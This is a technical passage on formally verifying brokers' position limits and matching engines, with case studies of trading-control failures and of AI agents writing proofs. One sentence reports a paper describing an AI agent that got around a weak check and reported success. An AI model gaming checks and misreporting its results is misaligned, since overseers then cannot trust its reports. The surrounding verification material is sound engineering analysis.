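- *p* is the customer's position, meaning the shares held now. It is negative if the customer has sold borrowed shares.
- *B* is the number of unfilled shares in the customer's open buy orders.
- *S* is the number of unfilled shares in the customer's open sell orders.
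- *L* is the limit, which applies in both directions.

The broker wants *p* to stay between −*L* and *L*. Checking only the current value of *p* is not enough, because the broker cannot control when an order fills once it is at the venue. With a limit of 10,000, a customer who holds 6,000 shares and has open buy orders for 8,000 is within the limit now, but will hold 14,000 if those orders fill.

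The broker therefore needs a property that covers every way in which the open orders could fill. The position would be highest if every buy order filled and no sell order did, and lowest in the opposite case. The invariant is

*p* + *B* ≤ *L* and *p* − *S* ≥ −*L*.

If both parts hold, no combination of fills can take the position past the limit. If either part fails, some combination can.

At the start *p*, *B* and *S* are all zero, so the invariant holds. Suppose it holds at some later moment, and one of these steps follows:

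- The customer submits a buy order for *q* shares. The check accepts it only if *p* + *B* + *q* ≤ *L*, and then adds *q* to *B*. The new total is the one that the check has just compared with *L*, so the first part still holds. The second part doesn't involve *B*.
- The venue fills *x* shares of a buy order. *p* rises by *x* and *B* falls by *x*, so *p* + *B* is unchanged. *p* − *S* rises by *x*, which takes it further above −*L*.
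- The venue cancels the remaining *r* shares of a buy order. *B* falls by *r*, so *p* + *B* falls too, and *p* − *S* is unchanged.

The same argument covers sell orders, with the two parts of the invariant swapped. Only the first step needs a check, and it is the only step the broker controls.

The proof needs a case for every step that can change the numbers. If a customer can enlarge an open order from 500 shares to 5,000, the program has to check the extra 4,500, and this case is easy to forget. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* describes a 2026 settlement by a broker that had not applied its price check to orders that clients amended electronically.

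The invariant is strict and will constrain some customers. A market maker with no shares might have five buy orders, each for 3,000 shares at a different price, and expect only one or two to fill, but the invariant counts all 15,000 shares. A broker that counts fewer relies on a forecast about the market and should record that forecast as an environment assumption.

### Open orders, races and cancellations

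Say the limit is 10,000 and a customer holds 6,000 shares, with 3,000 more in open buy orders and no open sell orders. Then *p* + *B* is 9,000, so the customer can buy up to 1,000 more.

A check that ignores open orders gets this wrong. If the customer submits a new order for 2,000 shares, the check adds 2,000 to 6,000, gets 8,000 and accepts the order. If all the open orders and the new one fill, the customer will hold 11,000 shares. Including *B* in the sum brings it to 11,000, so the check rejects the order.

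Even with the right formula, the check can fail if the broker has two gateways, which are programs that send orders to venues. Suppose each receives an order for 1,000 shares at nearly the same time:

| Step | Gateway 1 | Gateway 2 | Actual *p* + *B* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Reads a total of 9,000 | | 9,000 |
| 2 | | Reads a total of 9,000 | 9,000 |
| 3 | Adds 1,000, accepts and sends the order | | 10,000 |
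| 4 | | Adds 1,000, accepts and sends the order | 11,000 |

Programmers call this a race. The proof treated checking an order and adding it to *B* as a single step, but here another order can arrive between those actions. Ordinary tests could run for months without triggering the race, because the two orders might have to arrive within microseconds of each other. A model checker, a tool that explores every possible sequence of steps, would find it in a model with two gateways and four steps.

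One fix is to make the check and the update indivisible. Gateway 2 then has to wait until gateway 1 has added its 1,000 shares, so it reads a total of 10,000 and rejects its own order. This enforces the limit exactly, but every order has to wait its turn to use the shared total.

The other repair is to divide the room in advance, for example by giving each gateway an allowance of 500 shares. If *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the unused allowances, the invariant for buying becomes

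*p* + *B* + *a*₁ + *a*₂ ≤ *L*.

Gateway 1 may accept an order for *q* shares only if *q* ≤ *a*₁. When it does, *a*₁ falls by *q* and *B* rises by *q*. The sum doesn't change, so each gateway can check orders without information from the other. However, both gateways would reject an order for 800 shares even though the customer's limit allows another 1,000.

Cancellations cause a third problem. Suppose the customer asks to cancel the open orders for 3,000 shares, and the broker subtracts them from *B* as soon as it sends the request. Its records now show a total of 6,000, so it accepts a new order for 4,000. But the venue fills the old orders before the request arrives. When the new order fills as well, the customer holds 13,000 shares.

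The fix is to keep counting the old orders until the venue confirms the cancellation, and then subtract only the number of shares in the confirmation. If 1,200 of the 3,000 shares fill before the cancellation, the venue cancels 1,800. A broker that subtracted 3,000 because the fill report had not yet arrived would undercount by 1,200.

Late reports of fills are otherwise harmless. A purchase moves shares from *B* to *p*, so the broker's total for buying is correct both before and after it learns of the fill. If the broker learns late of a sale, its figure for *p* is temporarily too high, which makes the check too strict rather than too loose. But this holds only if a single update changes both *B* and *p*. If one program records positions and another records open orders, and the second processes a fill first, the shares are briefly missing from both records.

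The proof also does not cover trades that an exchange later undoes, as NYSE did with thousands of trades after it skipped its auctions in 2023. Suppose a customer with 9,000 shares sells 4,000, leaving 5,000, and then places buy orders for another 5,000, bringing the total to exactly 10,000. If the exchange undoes the sale, the customer has 9,000 shares again and the total is 14,000, even though the broker's check worked correctly. The broker can either state the assumption that trades are final or wait until a sale can no longer be undone before letting the customer reuse the room it created.

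### The check that Knight did not have

On August 1, 2012, the broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million because its order router sent millions of orders that nobody wanted. The router, called SMARS, divided each incoming "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to venues. It should have satisfied an invariant much like the position limit. For a parent order of *Q* shares, with *F* shares already filled and *O* shares in open child orders,

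*F* + *O* ≤ *Q*.

Knight's Power Peg feature used a counter for *F* to stop once the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers, and in 2005 it moved the counter to another part of SMARS without retesting the feature. In July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched it on. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers. When orders with the flag reached that server, Power Peg started up and kept sending child orders, however many had already filled.

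In 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to more than 4 million trades totaling 397 million shares. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight checked for erroneous orders before they reached SMARS. Proving that those checks worked would not have helped, because the 212 parent orders were ordinary customer orders. Such a proof helps only if whatever sits between the check and the market sends out no more than it receives. Knight did not compare the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, and the SEC found that the rule required a control immediately before orders left for the market. A check there would have worked regardless of which version of the code was running or what the staff did next.

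A firm-wide limit could also have contained the damage. Some of Knight's trading groups had position limits, but these ignored open orders, the same fault as in the example above. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any control on new orders. When trading opened, senior staff saw the position growing on a monitoring tool, but the tool did not display the limits, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when volume was high. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both purchases and short sales, more than 3,000 times the account's limit.

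Knight's compliance staff had reviewed its controls the year before and concluded that they satisfied the rule. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, a method that cannot find a missing control. It would have been more useful to start from the property that a program stops the next order once the firm's total exceeds its threshold. An attempt to prove this fails at once if the only control is a screen that people watch. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in what it called its first enforcement action under the rule.

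### One order, one basket, one firm

Ten years later, a trader at Citigroup's London broker tried to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order form had one field for the value of the basket and another for the number of units of a share index. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million in the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the trader had created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

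| What happened to the basket on May 2, 2022 | Stock orders | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entered by the trader | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks at order entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the trading algorithm | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after they had begun to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The trader noticed and cancelled the order 14 minutes after placing it, but Citigroup had already sold $1.4 billion of shares. The bank lost $48 million, and a European share index fell by about 4% within five minutes.

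The mistake began with a wrong unit, but the form could not have detected that by itself, because 58 million is a valid entry in either field. A limit on the basket's total value would have caught it. Citigroup had a hard block, which traders cannot override, of $2 billion on each stock order and none on the basket. All that an engineer could have proved from the $2 billion limit is that a basket of 349 orders never exceeds

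349 × $2 billion = $698 billion.

The block worked as designed but still let $196 billion of the basket through. Citigroup later reduced the limit to $250 million per order, which alone would still allow a basket of $87 billion, and added a $4 billion limit on the whole basket. Its New York desk had had a whole-basket limit since 2013, and the FCA concluded that one in London would have prevented the incident.

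A limit on each basket has the same weakness, since a trader could send several baskets. A check on the running total of everything open, such as *p* + *B*, avoids this. Customer limits may likewise fail to protect a broker's own capital. A broker with 100 customers and a limit of $50 million on each is allowing $5 billion in total. If it can afford to risk only $1 billion, it needs a separate check on the combined total.

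Citigroup also had soft blocks, which traders could override. The trader saw a single pop-up with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and overrode all the soft ones. Because a trader can always override a soft block, a formal model has to allow the order to continue, so an engineer can't prove anything with the block that they couldn't prove without it. Soft blocks can still prevent many mistakes, but the evidence for that has to come from how often traders heed them.

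Missing data made the trader's mistake harder to see. The soft block for baskets over $100 million triggered, but it could not display the basket's value because it had no market data. The trader checked one field that should have shown the value. Because the price feed for the index was down, the program used a price of −1, multiplied it by 58 million and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. A final confirmation box showed the correct remaining value of about $196 billion, but the trader clicked "OK". A specification should state what a check does when an input is missing, and the safe choice for a size limit is usually to reject the order.

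Rejecting an order is not always safe. The PRA describes an earlier incident, in May 2018, in which a Citigroup desk intended to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares at a day's closing price to move a client's holding from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its size limit. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent 2 million shares of it to the closing auction. Nobody sent the sale in time, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. A check on net exposure would have counted the intended purchase and sale as zero because they cancelled out. The position-limit invariant counts open buy and sell orders separately because one side can fail while the other fills.

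The two UK regulators fined Citigroup a total of about £61.6 million. One of the PRA's criticisms was that the firm had tested its trading systems one at a time and never followed an order through all of them.

### Thresholds that stop nothing

A check can be correct and in the right place but still have no effect because its threshold is too high. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) describes a limit of 5 million shares per order on a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, so a single order could equal about 63 days of normal trading. Some other limits were as high as 25 million shares, and Merrill reduced these to 50,000 after the investigation began. According to SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, senior managers of the business units chose many of the thresholds.

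The SEC blamed Merrill's controls for at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014. The most extreme involved shares of the oil company Anadarko. Bats, NYSE and Nasdaq's *Six Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch $3 Million* (2016) describes how a trader entered an order to sell 400,000 shares in the last minute of trading on May 17, 2013. Worried that part of it was stuck in the firm's system, the trader entered another for 150,000 with instructions to trade aggressively. The price fell from $90.24 to one cent in the last second of the day, and the exchanges later canceled the trades at $87.56 or below.

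Fortune reported that Merrill's controls would have allowed an order for 10 million Anadarko shares. Even a much tighter size limit, such as 30% of the stock's average daily volume, would have allowed the trader's two orders, which totaled 550,000 shares. The first order was about 12% of average daily volume, which implies a daily volume of around 3.3 million shares and a limit of about a million. The relevant property was about price, for example that no order may sell at more than a few percent below the last quotation. A check that looks only at an order's limit price cannot enforce this for a market order, which has none. The check has to give the order a limit price or test the price of each child order.

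The duplicate order also involved a failure to track open shares. If the trader's screen did not show whether the first order had traded, the program should have counted all 400,000 shares as open. Merrill's limits would still have allowed the second order, but the count might have shown the trader that the first was still live.

A proof cannot detect a threshold that never blocks an order, so a verifier needs another test. The verifier could run the model with and without the check on the firm's past orders, including its known mistakes. If the results never differ, the check had no effect on those orders. Merrill had many mistakes to test, having asked the exchanges to cancel clearly erroneous trades more than 200 times in just over three years. It paid $12.5 million to the SEC and $3 million to the exchanges. Like Knight, it settled without admitting or denying the findings.

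Regulators are still finding the same fault. FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* reports a settlement over controls at TD Securities and its predecessor, Cowen, between November 2021 and April 2026. The details match a settlement that FindKnowDo describes without naming the firm. The firm compared orders with average daily volume but set the threshold at 500%, and later reduced it to 30%. For the stock in the SEC's Merrill example, these thresholds would be 395,000 and 23,700 shares. Until July 2025 the firm also lacked an adequate system for recording and reviewing traders' overrides of soft blocks. According to FindKnowDo, the predecessor told four other regulators in 2023 that it had fixed these problems or was fixing them, but it had not. The $85,000 fine was part of a total of $225,000, which is small compared with the cost of rebuilding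 a trading firm's controls.

The SEC also charged Liquidnet, which runs an ATS, under Rule 15c3-5 for failing to set correct credit caps, according to Global Relay's *SEC fines ATS operator over Market Access Rule, Reg ATS violations*.

### Prices below zero

Limits in money are harder to enforce than limits in shares because prices move without anyone placing an order. If a customer may hold at most $1 million of a stock and buys $990,000 worth, a 2% rise in the price breaches the limit, and no check on orders can prevent it. Futures brokers require a deposit against losses, called initial margin, before a customer opens a position, and they can close the position if losses later use up too much of the deposit. Both controls depend on prices, and on April 20, 2020, oil futures prices fell below zero, which the programs at one large broker could not handle.

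That day a benchmark US crude oil future settled at −$37.63 a barrel, because traders with nowhere to store oil were paying others to take it. The CFTC's *In the Matter of Interactive Brokers LLC* (2021), an order from the US futures regulator, describes two faults at the broker. One was in the formula for initial margin on a contract called WTI. To buy a contract, a customer needed the smaller of two amounts:

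min(value of the contract, $8,462.50).

The second amount was the broker's usual requirement for the day. Capping it at the contract's value makes sense if prices cannot be negative, because a buyer of a $2,500 contract can lose at most $2,500, and a deposit of that size covers any loss. An engineer could prove this in one line from that assumption.

Each contract is for 1,000 barrels, so at $2.50 a barrel it was worth $2,500. A customer with $100,000 could buy 40 contracts instead of the 11 that the usual margin requirement would have allowed. At the settlement price, each contract bought at $2.50 had lost $40,130, so the customer would have lost $1.6 million on 40 contracts, compared with about $441,000 on 11. Even the usual margin would have covered only about a fifth of the loss on each contract.

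The other fault was in the market data program, which treated negative prices as errors and discarded them. This is a reasonable way to protect a system from bad data, but it left the credit system overestimating the value of customers' accounts, so it did not try to close positions that were deep in loss. Customers could not see the negative prices, and once the price was below zero they could not enter orders to sell what they held.

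A risk check should also let customers reduce their risk, and engineers can specify this as a property. For the position limit, a customer with *p* shares and no open sell orders must always be able to submit an order to sell all of them. This property holds because the check compares *p* − *p*, which is zero, with −*L*. Interactive Brokers' system would have violated the same property at any negative price.

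A solver would easily have found a negative price if nobody had ruled it out. When Imandra's tool produced a market with a negative offer in the UBS case study, the modellers added the assumption that prices are positive, which was right for shares but would have been wrong for oil. CME Group, which runs the exchange where the benchmark contract trades, had been warning about negative oil prices in notices since April 3. Interactive Brokers had begun testing the necessary changes but had not switched them on. It compensated 272 customers for more than $82.57 million in losses and paid a $1.75 million penalty, also without admitting or denying the findings.

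### Monitors for payment systems

The published proofs about matching, such as Garg and Sarswat's, do not include limits on what a trader may hold. Brokers' checks are also harder for outsiders to study than a dark pool. Rule 15c3-5 requires a broker to keep a description of its controls for examiners but does not require the broker to publish it, so outsiders cannot build a model from it the way Ignatovich and Passmore did from UBS's form describing its dark pool.

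The closest formal work is on payment systems. Christian Colombo, Gordon Pace and colleagues at the University of Malta have applied runtime verification to a service that issued prepaid virtual payment cards. In runtime verification, engineers write a property in a formal language, and a tool turns it into a monitor that checks each event as the system runs. The properties for the card service included limits on how much money users could move. A monitor cannot prove anything about future events, but it runs against the real program and so does not rely on an accurate model of it.

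The Maltese group had to decide whether the system should wait for the monitor. Holding every payment for approval lets the monitor block a bad one but slows all the others. If the monitor runs separately, the system stays fast, but several more payments may go through before a violation is detected. They chose to let the monitor run behind the system and, when it finds a violation, to stop the system and reverse the recent actions with "compensations", such as a refund for a payment.

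This is less suitable for trading. A refund restores the original balance, but a broker can usually reverse a purchase of shares only by selling them at whatever price the market offers. Knight's staff could see the unwanted positions building up, and the firm still lost $460 million on them.

The proof of the position limit suggests a compromise in which only some events have to wait for the check. Accepting or enlarging an order can break the invariant, so the check must finish before the order leaves. The monitor can process fills and confirmed cancellations a little late, because they cannot break the invariant. The only downside of this delay is that the check may reject some orders that the customer had room for.

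## Checking that the running system behaves like the verified model

The proof that a customer stays within the position limit applies to the broker's program only if the program behaves like the model. To gain confidence that it does, engineers can generate the program from the proof, test it against the model, replay its logs through the model, check it while it runs, or prove theorems about the program itself.

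### Generating the program from the proof, or the reverse

Garg and Sarswat proved a matching function correct in Coq, then used Coq to translate it into OCaml. This avoids rewriting the algorithm by hand, which is a common source of mistakes. They call such a program "guaranteed to be bug-free" and suitable for direct use at an exchange, but their theorem covers only the Coq function. The exchange would also rely on Coq's translator, the OCaml compiler, and the code that turns network messages into the model's four numbers.

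The program and the verified model can also handle numbers differently. Whole numbers in Coq have no upper limit, while Garg and Sarswat's program represents a market order to buy as a bid at the largest number the system supports. A calculation that is correct in the proof could give a wrong result in the program if it exceeds that number.

*A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) avoids translation into another language. Lean is both a theorem prover and a programming language, so engineers can prove theorems about the same definitions that they compile and run, though they still have to trust the compiler.

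Most venues already have a matching engine and are unlikely to replace it with one written in a theorem prover. Engineers can instead translate the existing code into the prover's language. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, describe doing this for production cryptographic code written in Rust, with AI systems writing the proofs. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports about 5,100 theorems and 125,000 lines of AI-written proof, at an estimated cost of a few dollars per line of Rust. At that rate, verifying a 10,000-line program would cost tens of thousands of dollars, although a matching engine might be harder or easier to verify than cryptographic code.

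Such a proof covers only the code the engineers translated, and only under the stated conditions. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes its guarantee as covering all inputs that satisfy the preconditions. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) verifies a library used by the messaging app Signal without changing its executable code, but the proof covers only the portable version. Computers that run the library's faster versions, which use special processor instructions, are running unverified code.

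Faults can also survive a proof if the specification is too weak. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which covers security software written and verified by AI agents, describes a transposed key derivation that passed every proof obligation. Similarly, a settlement program that mistakenly took money from the seller and gave it to the buyer would still satisfy the property that total balances never change. The paper also describes an agent that got around a weak check and reported success.

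### Tests generated from the model

When engineers cannot translate the code, they can use the model to choose tests and calculate the expected results. Imandra's tools, for instance, can divide a model's inputs into regions, so that all inputs in a region follow the same path through the model, and pick a test from each. This covers rare combinations that a person might not think of, such as those that caused problems in the UBS model.

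But the regions come from the model, and the program may divide the inputs differently. Suppose a buy order pegged to the midpoint has the price

min(midpoint, limit).

The model has two regions here, one where the limit is below the midpoint and one where it is at or above it. With national quotes of $10.03 and $10.05, tests with limits of $10.02 and $10.20 should give prices of $10.02 and $10.04. A program that wrongly rounds half cents down passes both tests. It fails only when the spread is an odd number of cents, as with quotes of $10.03 and $10.06, where the midpoint is $10.045. Because the model treats odd and even spreads alike, the tool won't necessarily test both.

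Generated tests would also miss an undisclosed feature, such as UBS's natural-only restriction, except by accident.

### Replaying an exchange's log

Garg and Sarswat built a checker that compares an exchange's actual trades with those of their verified program. An exchange keeps an order book log, which lists every instruction it received, and a trade book, which lists every match. The checker runs the verified program on the order book log and, for each instruction, checks whether the program's matches and the trade book show the same number of shares traded between each buyer and seller. By the uniqueness theorem, a mismatch means that the exchange's recorded matches break at least one of the three properties for the logged orders.

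Real logs contain instructions that the model lacks, so a preprocessing step converts them first:

- The step turns a change to an order into a deletion and a new order. At the exchange in the study, reducing an order's size keeps its time stamp, while increasing the size or changing the price gives it a new one.
- An immediate-or-cancel order becomes an ordinary order followed by a deletion.
- A stop-loss order, which becomes active when a set event occurs, such as a trade below a chosen price, enters the converted log at the time the exchange recorded for that event.

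These conversions limit what the checker can detect. The exchange supplies the time at which a stop-loss order became active, so the checker will not detect a wrong time. The uniqueness theorem also does not strictly cover reduced orders, because they keep their old time stamps. Garg and Sarswat would prefer to extend the matching algorithm to handle iceberg orders, which need what they call "preprocessing hacks".

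They demonstrated the checker on logs for two stocks, which they made by preprocessing and masking real exchange data. The checker processed both in less than a second.

| | Instructions | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First stock | About 16,000 | No mismatch |
| Second stock | About 15,000 | A mismatch, which they traced to a deletion logged before the order it deleted |

This sequence could cause a mismatch. Suppose the log shows the deletion of sell order 7, then its arrival, then the arrival of sell order 8 at the same price. The verified program finds nothing to delete, then adds order 7 to its book. When a buyer arrives, the program matches the buyer with order 7. If the exchange had cancelled order 7, its trade book will show a match with order 8 instead.

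The exchange may have handled the two instructions in the right sequence and only logged them in the wrong one. Garg and Sarswat do not report that any trader lost out. Their result is good evidence that the checker can find a rare inconsistency among thousands of instructions, but two stocks are too few to estimate how often exchanges match orders incorrectly.

A checker of this kind cannot detect an order that is missing from the log. Suppose a trader bids $10.02 for a stock, and a fault at the exchange loses the order before it is logged. A seller then trades with another bid at $10.01. The verified program reads the same log, finds no bid at $10.02 and produces the same trade. The checker reports no mismatch, although the exchange has passed over the best bid.

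To find the missing order, a regulator would need a record from outside the exchange, such as the broker's list of the orders it sent. Numbering orders on arrival would help it find only those lost after being numbered.

Software projects outside finance also replay logs through models. *Federated Formal Verification* (Falda, 2026) lists etcd, MongoDB and Microsoft's CCF as examples, all systems in which several servers keep copies of the same data. At CCF, model checking, simulation and log replay together caught six bugs before they reached production.

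### Proofs and runtime checks at Bullish

Falda works at the crypto exchange Bullish, and most of the paper is about Bullish's trading platform, Mercury. Mercury uses Raft, a published method by which several servers agree on a single log even if some crash. A single log matters for trading because two copies of a matching engine that processed the same orders in a different sequence could give the shares to different people.

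Bullish proved that its version of Raft keeps the servers' logs consistent. The proofs cover features that some earlier work left out, such as changing the set of servers, handing over leadership and discarding old log entries. They also cover five progress properties, including that all the logs eventually agree. One of these properties depends on random waiting times, so its proof relies partly on a probabilistic model. The proofs assume that a faulty server stops working rather than sending false messages.

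Engineers wrote the Raft model in TLA+, a language for describing systems that change step by step. The model's proof initially depended on 26 unproved statements. Some were awkward to prove in TLA+'s proof system, so Bullish proved corresponding theorems in Coq or Lean and had the TLA+ proof cite them. Each time a programmer submits a change, the build process checks the cited proofs and fails if one is missing or uses an unproved assumption. The TLA+ proof now cites 18 theorems, all proved in both Coq and Lean. AI agents did much of the work, but their results were accepted only if they passed the proof tools' checks.

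The other part of the project concerns the arithmetic in Mercury's matching engine. Five routines are used in every price, fee and funding calculation, and Bullish checked each with six tools. It ran one of those tools on a reference version written in C, whereas the production engine runs on Java. About 1,720 further proof obligations cover matters such as the small remainders that rounding leaves in the exchange's liquidity pools. Falda does not list price-time priority among the properties proved.

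Bullish uses runtime checks to connect the models to the Java code. A programmer names the TLA+ invariants that a piece of code should satisfy, and a tool generates Java checks for them. If someone edits the TLA+ file, the tool has to generate the checks again. The translation rules are handwritten and tested, but nobody has proved that they preserve meaning.

Each check has one of three settings. The strictest stops a test with an error. The default counts violations and writes a limited number of warnings, while the setting for the fastest code only counts violations. Some checks do not run if Java's assertions are off in production. The checks can therefore reveal a violation in live trading, but they would not block the transaction that caused it. Only 7 of the 18 cited Raft theorems have runtime checks on production code.

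Falda reports four production bugs:

1. A funding charge could have been too large by a factor of 10¹². Holders of perpetual futures, which have no expiry date, regularly pay one another a charge called funding. The program had omitted a step that converts the funding rate to the right scale, so under certain conditions a charge of five cents would have become $50 billion.
2. The memory manager of a library that handles JSON, a common data format, could calculate a number too large for its field, which would wrap around to a small one.
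3. A library that reads web requests calculated the number of bytes processed in a way that the C language leaves undefined.
4. Another part of the JSON library broke the rules for how programs should request and release memory.

A generated check caught the funding bug by failing in a unit test on real data, after engineers had reorganized the arithmetic. Falda argues that earlier verification projects could not have found it, which is true mainly because they dealt with consensus and did not model financial arithmetic. CBMC, a tool that searches C code for violations within fixed bounds, found the other three bugs, all of which standard memory checkers and random testing had missed.

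The generated checks also caught a fault that is not in Falda's count of four. When an order took only part of the liquidity at one price level, the program charged for the whole level. If 100 units cost $1,000 and the trader needed only 40, the program would have delivered 40 units but charged $1,000 instead of $400.

Tools that examined or ran the actual code found all five of these bugs, and none came to light through a failed Coq or Lean proof. The runtime checks did, however, depend on the formal specification. This suggests that a venue with a limited budget should check its code against a few important invariants before proving many more theorems about a model.

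### The seventeen hours

Bullish closed the 26 assumptions in 17 hours on April 26, 2026, using one AI agent to coordinate twenty others. The agents spent the first nine hours building the infrastructure and closed no assumptions in that time. They then closed 21 in two hours and the rest by hour 14. Coq took a median of 34 seconds to check a theorem, while writing one took about half an hour.

| Baseline | Effort | Reported speed-up |
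| --- | --- | --- |
| The team's estimate for one specialist clearing all 26 | 5 to 7 months | 50 to 60 times |
| The team's earlier method, for one assumption | 30 to 40 hours | About 60 times |
| IronFleet, a Microsoft research project that verified a similar protocol | 3.7 person-years | 453 or 635 times |

The same team produced the first two baselines, and neither measures someone doing this job the old way. IronFleet's figure is independent, but the comparison is poor. The ratio of 635 is based on eight-hour days, 365 days a year, and a normal working week gives 453. Falda also warns that IronFleet dealt with a different protocol and included a proof about the executable program, which Bullish does not have. IronFleet's 3.7 years covered a whole verification project, while the 17 hours were spent on the remaining assumptions in an existing proof.

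All three ratios compare a specialist's working time with elapsed time, during which up to seven agents worked at once. They leave out the cost of running the agents. The speed-up is probably still large, since half an hour to write a theorem is far less than 30 hours, but the evidence does not support a precise figure.

### When the cited theorem means something else

The build process can confirm that Coq proved the cited theorem, but a person has to judge whether the theorem means the same as the TLA+ statement it replaces. Falda calls this judgment a "correspondence certificate" and names the lack of a formal proof for it as the method's main open problem.

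Bullish found one case in which the judgment was wrong. The TLA+ statement was about the logs of any two servers. In simplified form, it was

for all logs *a* and *b*, *P*(*a*, *b*),

while the Coq theorem was

for all logs *a* and *b*, if *a* and *b* share a common ancestor, then *P*(*a*, *b*).

The Coq proof was correct, but it did not cover pairs of logs with no common ancestor. Apalache, a tool that searches for counterexamples up to a fixed number of steps, found a counterexample to the original statement in six steps. Bullish then added the missing condition to the TLA+ statement. Anyone who wants to use the version without the condition has to prove separately that the condition always holds.

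Proving the theorem in Lean as well might not have helped. A second prover guards against a fault in the first, but it would not expose the error if both proved the same narrower theorem. Apalache helped because it worked from the TLA+ statement itself. A trading venue could make the same mistake by proving that a program ranks *displayed* orders correctly and citing the result for all orders.

### Proofs about machine code

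The IronFleet team connected its proof to an executable program it had written for the purpose. In November 2026, Google DeepMind went further by proving properties of the compiled form of code already in wide use. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents verified security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal messaging protocol, without modifying it.

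Researchers and AI models wrote the security goals in Lean, and people reviewed every one. The project also needed an exact description of what each relevant processor instruction does. Together, the goals and the processor description come to about 26,000 lines, which readers have to trust. AI agents then wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which nobody has to read because Lean checks them. The announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives a lower figure of over three million. The work took four weeks.

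The proofs are about machine instructions, so they do not depend on the compiler being correct. They show, for example, that a stolen key does not expose earlier messages and that a conversation can become secure again after an attacker has had temporary access. Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, quotes a report that the analysis found no new vulnerabilities in the parts it covered.

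The team also put two long-fixed bugs back into test copies of the program, and the agents proved that each faulty version violated a security theorem. This helps test the specification, because a theorem that also held for the faulty versions would have been too weak. A trading venue could do the same by reintroducing a past fault, such as UBS's sub-penny pegged orders, and confirming that the proof fails.

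According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), DeepMind verified a small command-line tool linked to libsignal, and the proofs cover one-to-one sessions and messages. VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) adds that the team compiled one version of the library for 64-bit ARM computers running Linux. The proofs do not cover the phone apps, group chats, key generation or leaks through timing or power use, and they assume that the underlying cryptography is sound.

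The security firm Zellic has published a smaller proof about a complete program for the x86 processors common in servers. The proof covers the program from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) lists assumptions that would matter to any trading firm using this method: the processor must match the one in Zellic's test machine, Linux must not refuse certain requests for memory, and nothing outside may interfere with the program.

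The condition on the processor matters in practice because the standard C library on Linux chooses between several versions of the same routine depending on the processor. On Zellic's machine, a routine for comparing two pieces of text had 316 instructions. If a firm moved the same program to a different server, the program might run instructions that the proof does not cover.

AlphaProof Code shows that proofs can now cover the unmodified machine code of a demanding piece of software. No one knows yet whether they can do so for a production matching engine. Zellic's current model covers only programs that do one thing at a time, and a gateway serving thousands of customers usually does many at once. Bullish's Java engine would pose another problem. Java normally compiles the busiest parts of a program while it runs, so engineers have no single file of machine code to verify in advance.

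### Cryptographic proof that a program ran

A proof about a program does not show that the venue ran that program, but cryptography can provide evidence that it did. Goldberg, Levit and colleagues (2023) work with Cairo, a language whose programs can produce a cryptographic proof that a result came from a correct run. Anyone can check this proof with much less computation than repeating the run would take. The team added tools for proving in Lean that a compiled Cairo program meets its specification, and used them on calculations for digital signatures and similar cryptography.

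They did not apply this to order matching, but the two types of proof could be combined there. A Lean proof would establish that the matching program follows price-time priority, and a cryptographic proof would show that the day's trades came from that program. A venue that ran an old version by mistake could not produce a valid proof for its trades. A venue could still leave an order out of the input, so traders would need signed receipts for their orders to show that one was missing. Producing the cryptographic proofs takes much more computation than running the program, so a venue would probably produce them afterwards, for batches of trades.

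### What can still differ

The table compares four methods on faults that a trading venue might have. It assumes that the model includes pegged orders.

| Fault | Tests from the model | Log replay | Runtime check | Proof about the program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The program rounds half-cent midpoints | Found if a test uses an odd spread | Found once it changes a trade | Found if the check covers prices | Found |
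| The gateway loses an order before logging it | Missed | Missed | Missed, unless the gateway has its own check | Found only if the proof includes the gateway |
| One server runs an old version | Missed if testers used the new one | Found once it changes a trade | Found only if the old version has the check | Missed |
| The price feed is late | Missed | Missed if the replay uses the same prices | Missed without a second source | Missed |

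Knight Capital's failure, in which one of eight servers lacked the new code, belongs in the third row. A simple defense is to calculate a digital fingerprint of the verified file and compare it with the fingerprint of the file on every production server before trading starts. The fingerprint would not cover settings stored outside that file. A risk check that works for every limit *L* will also enforce a mistyped limit, such as 5,000,000 instead of 50,000, so the settings need their own review and change log.

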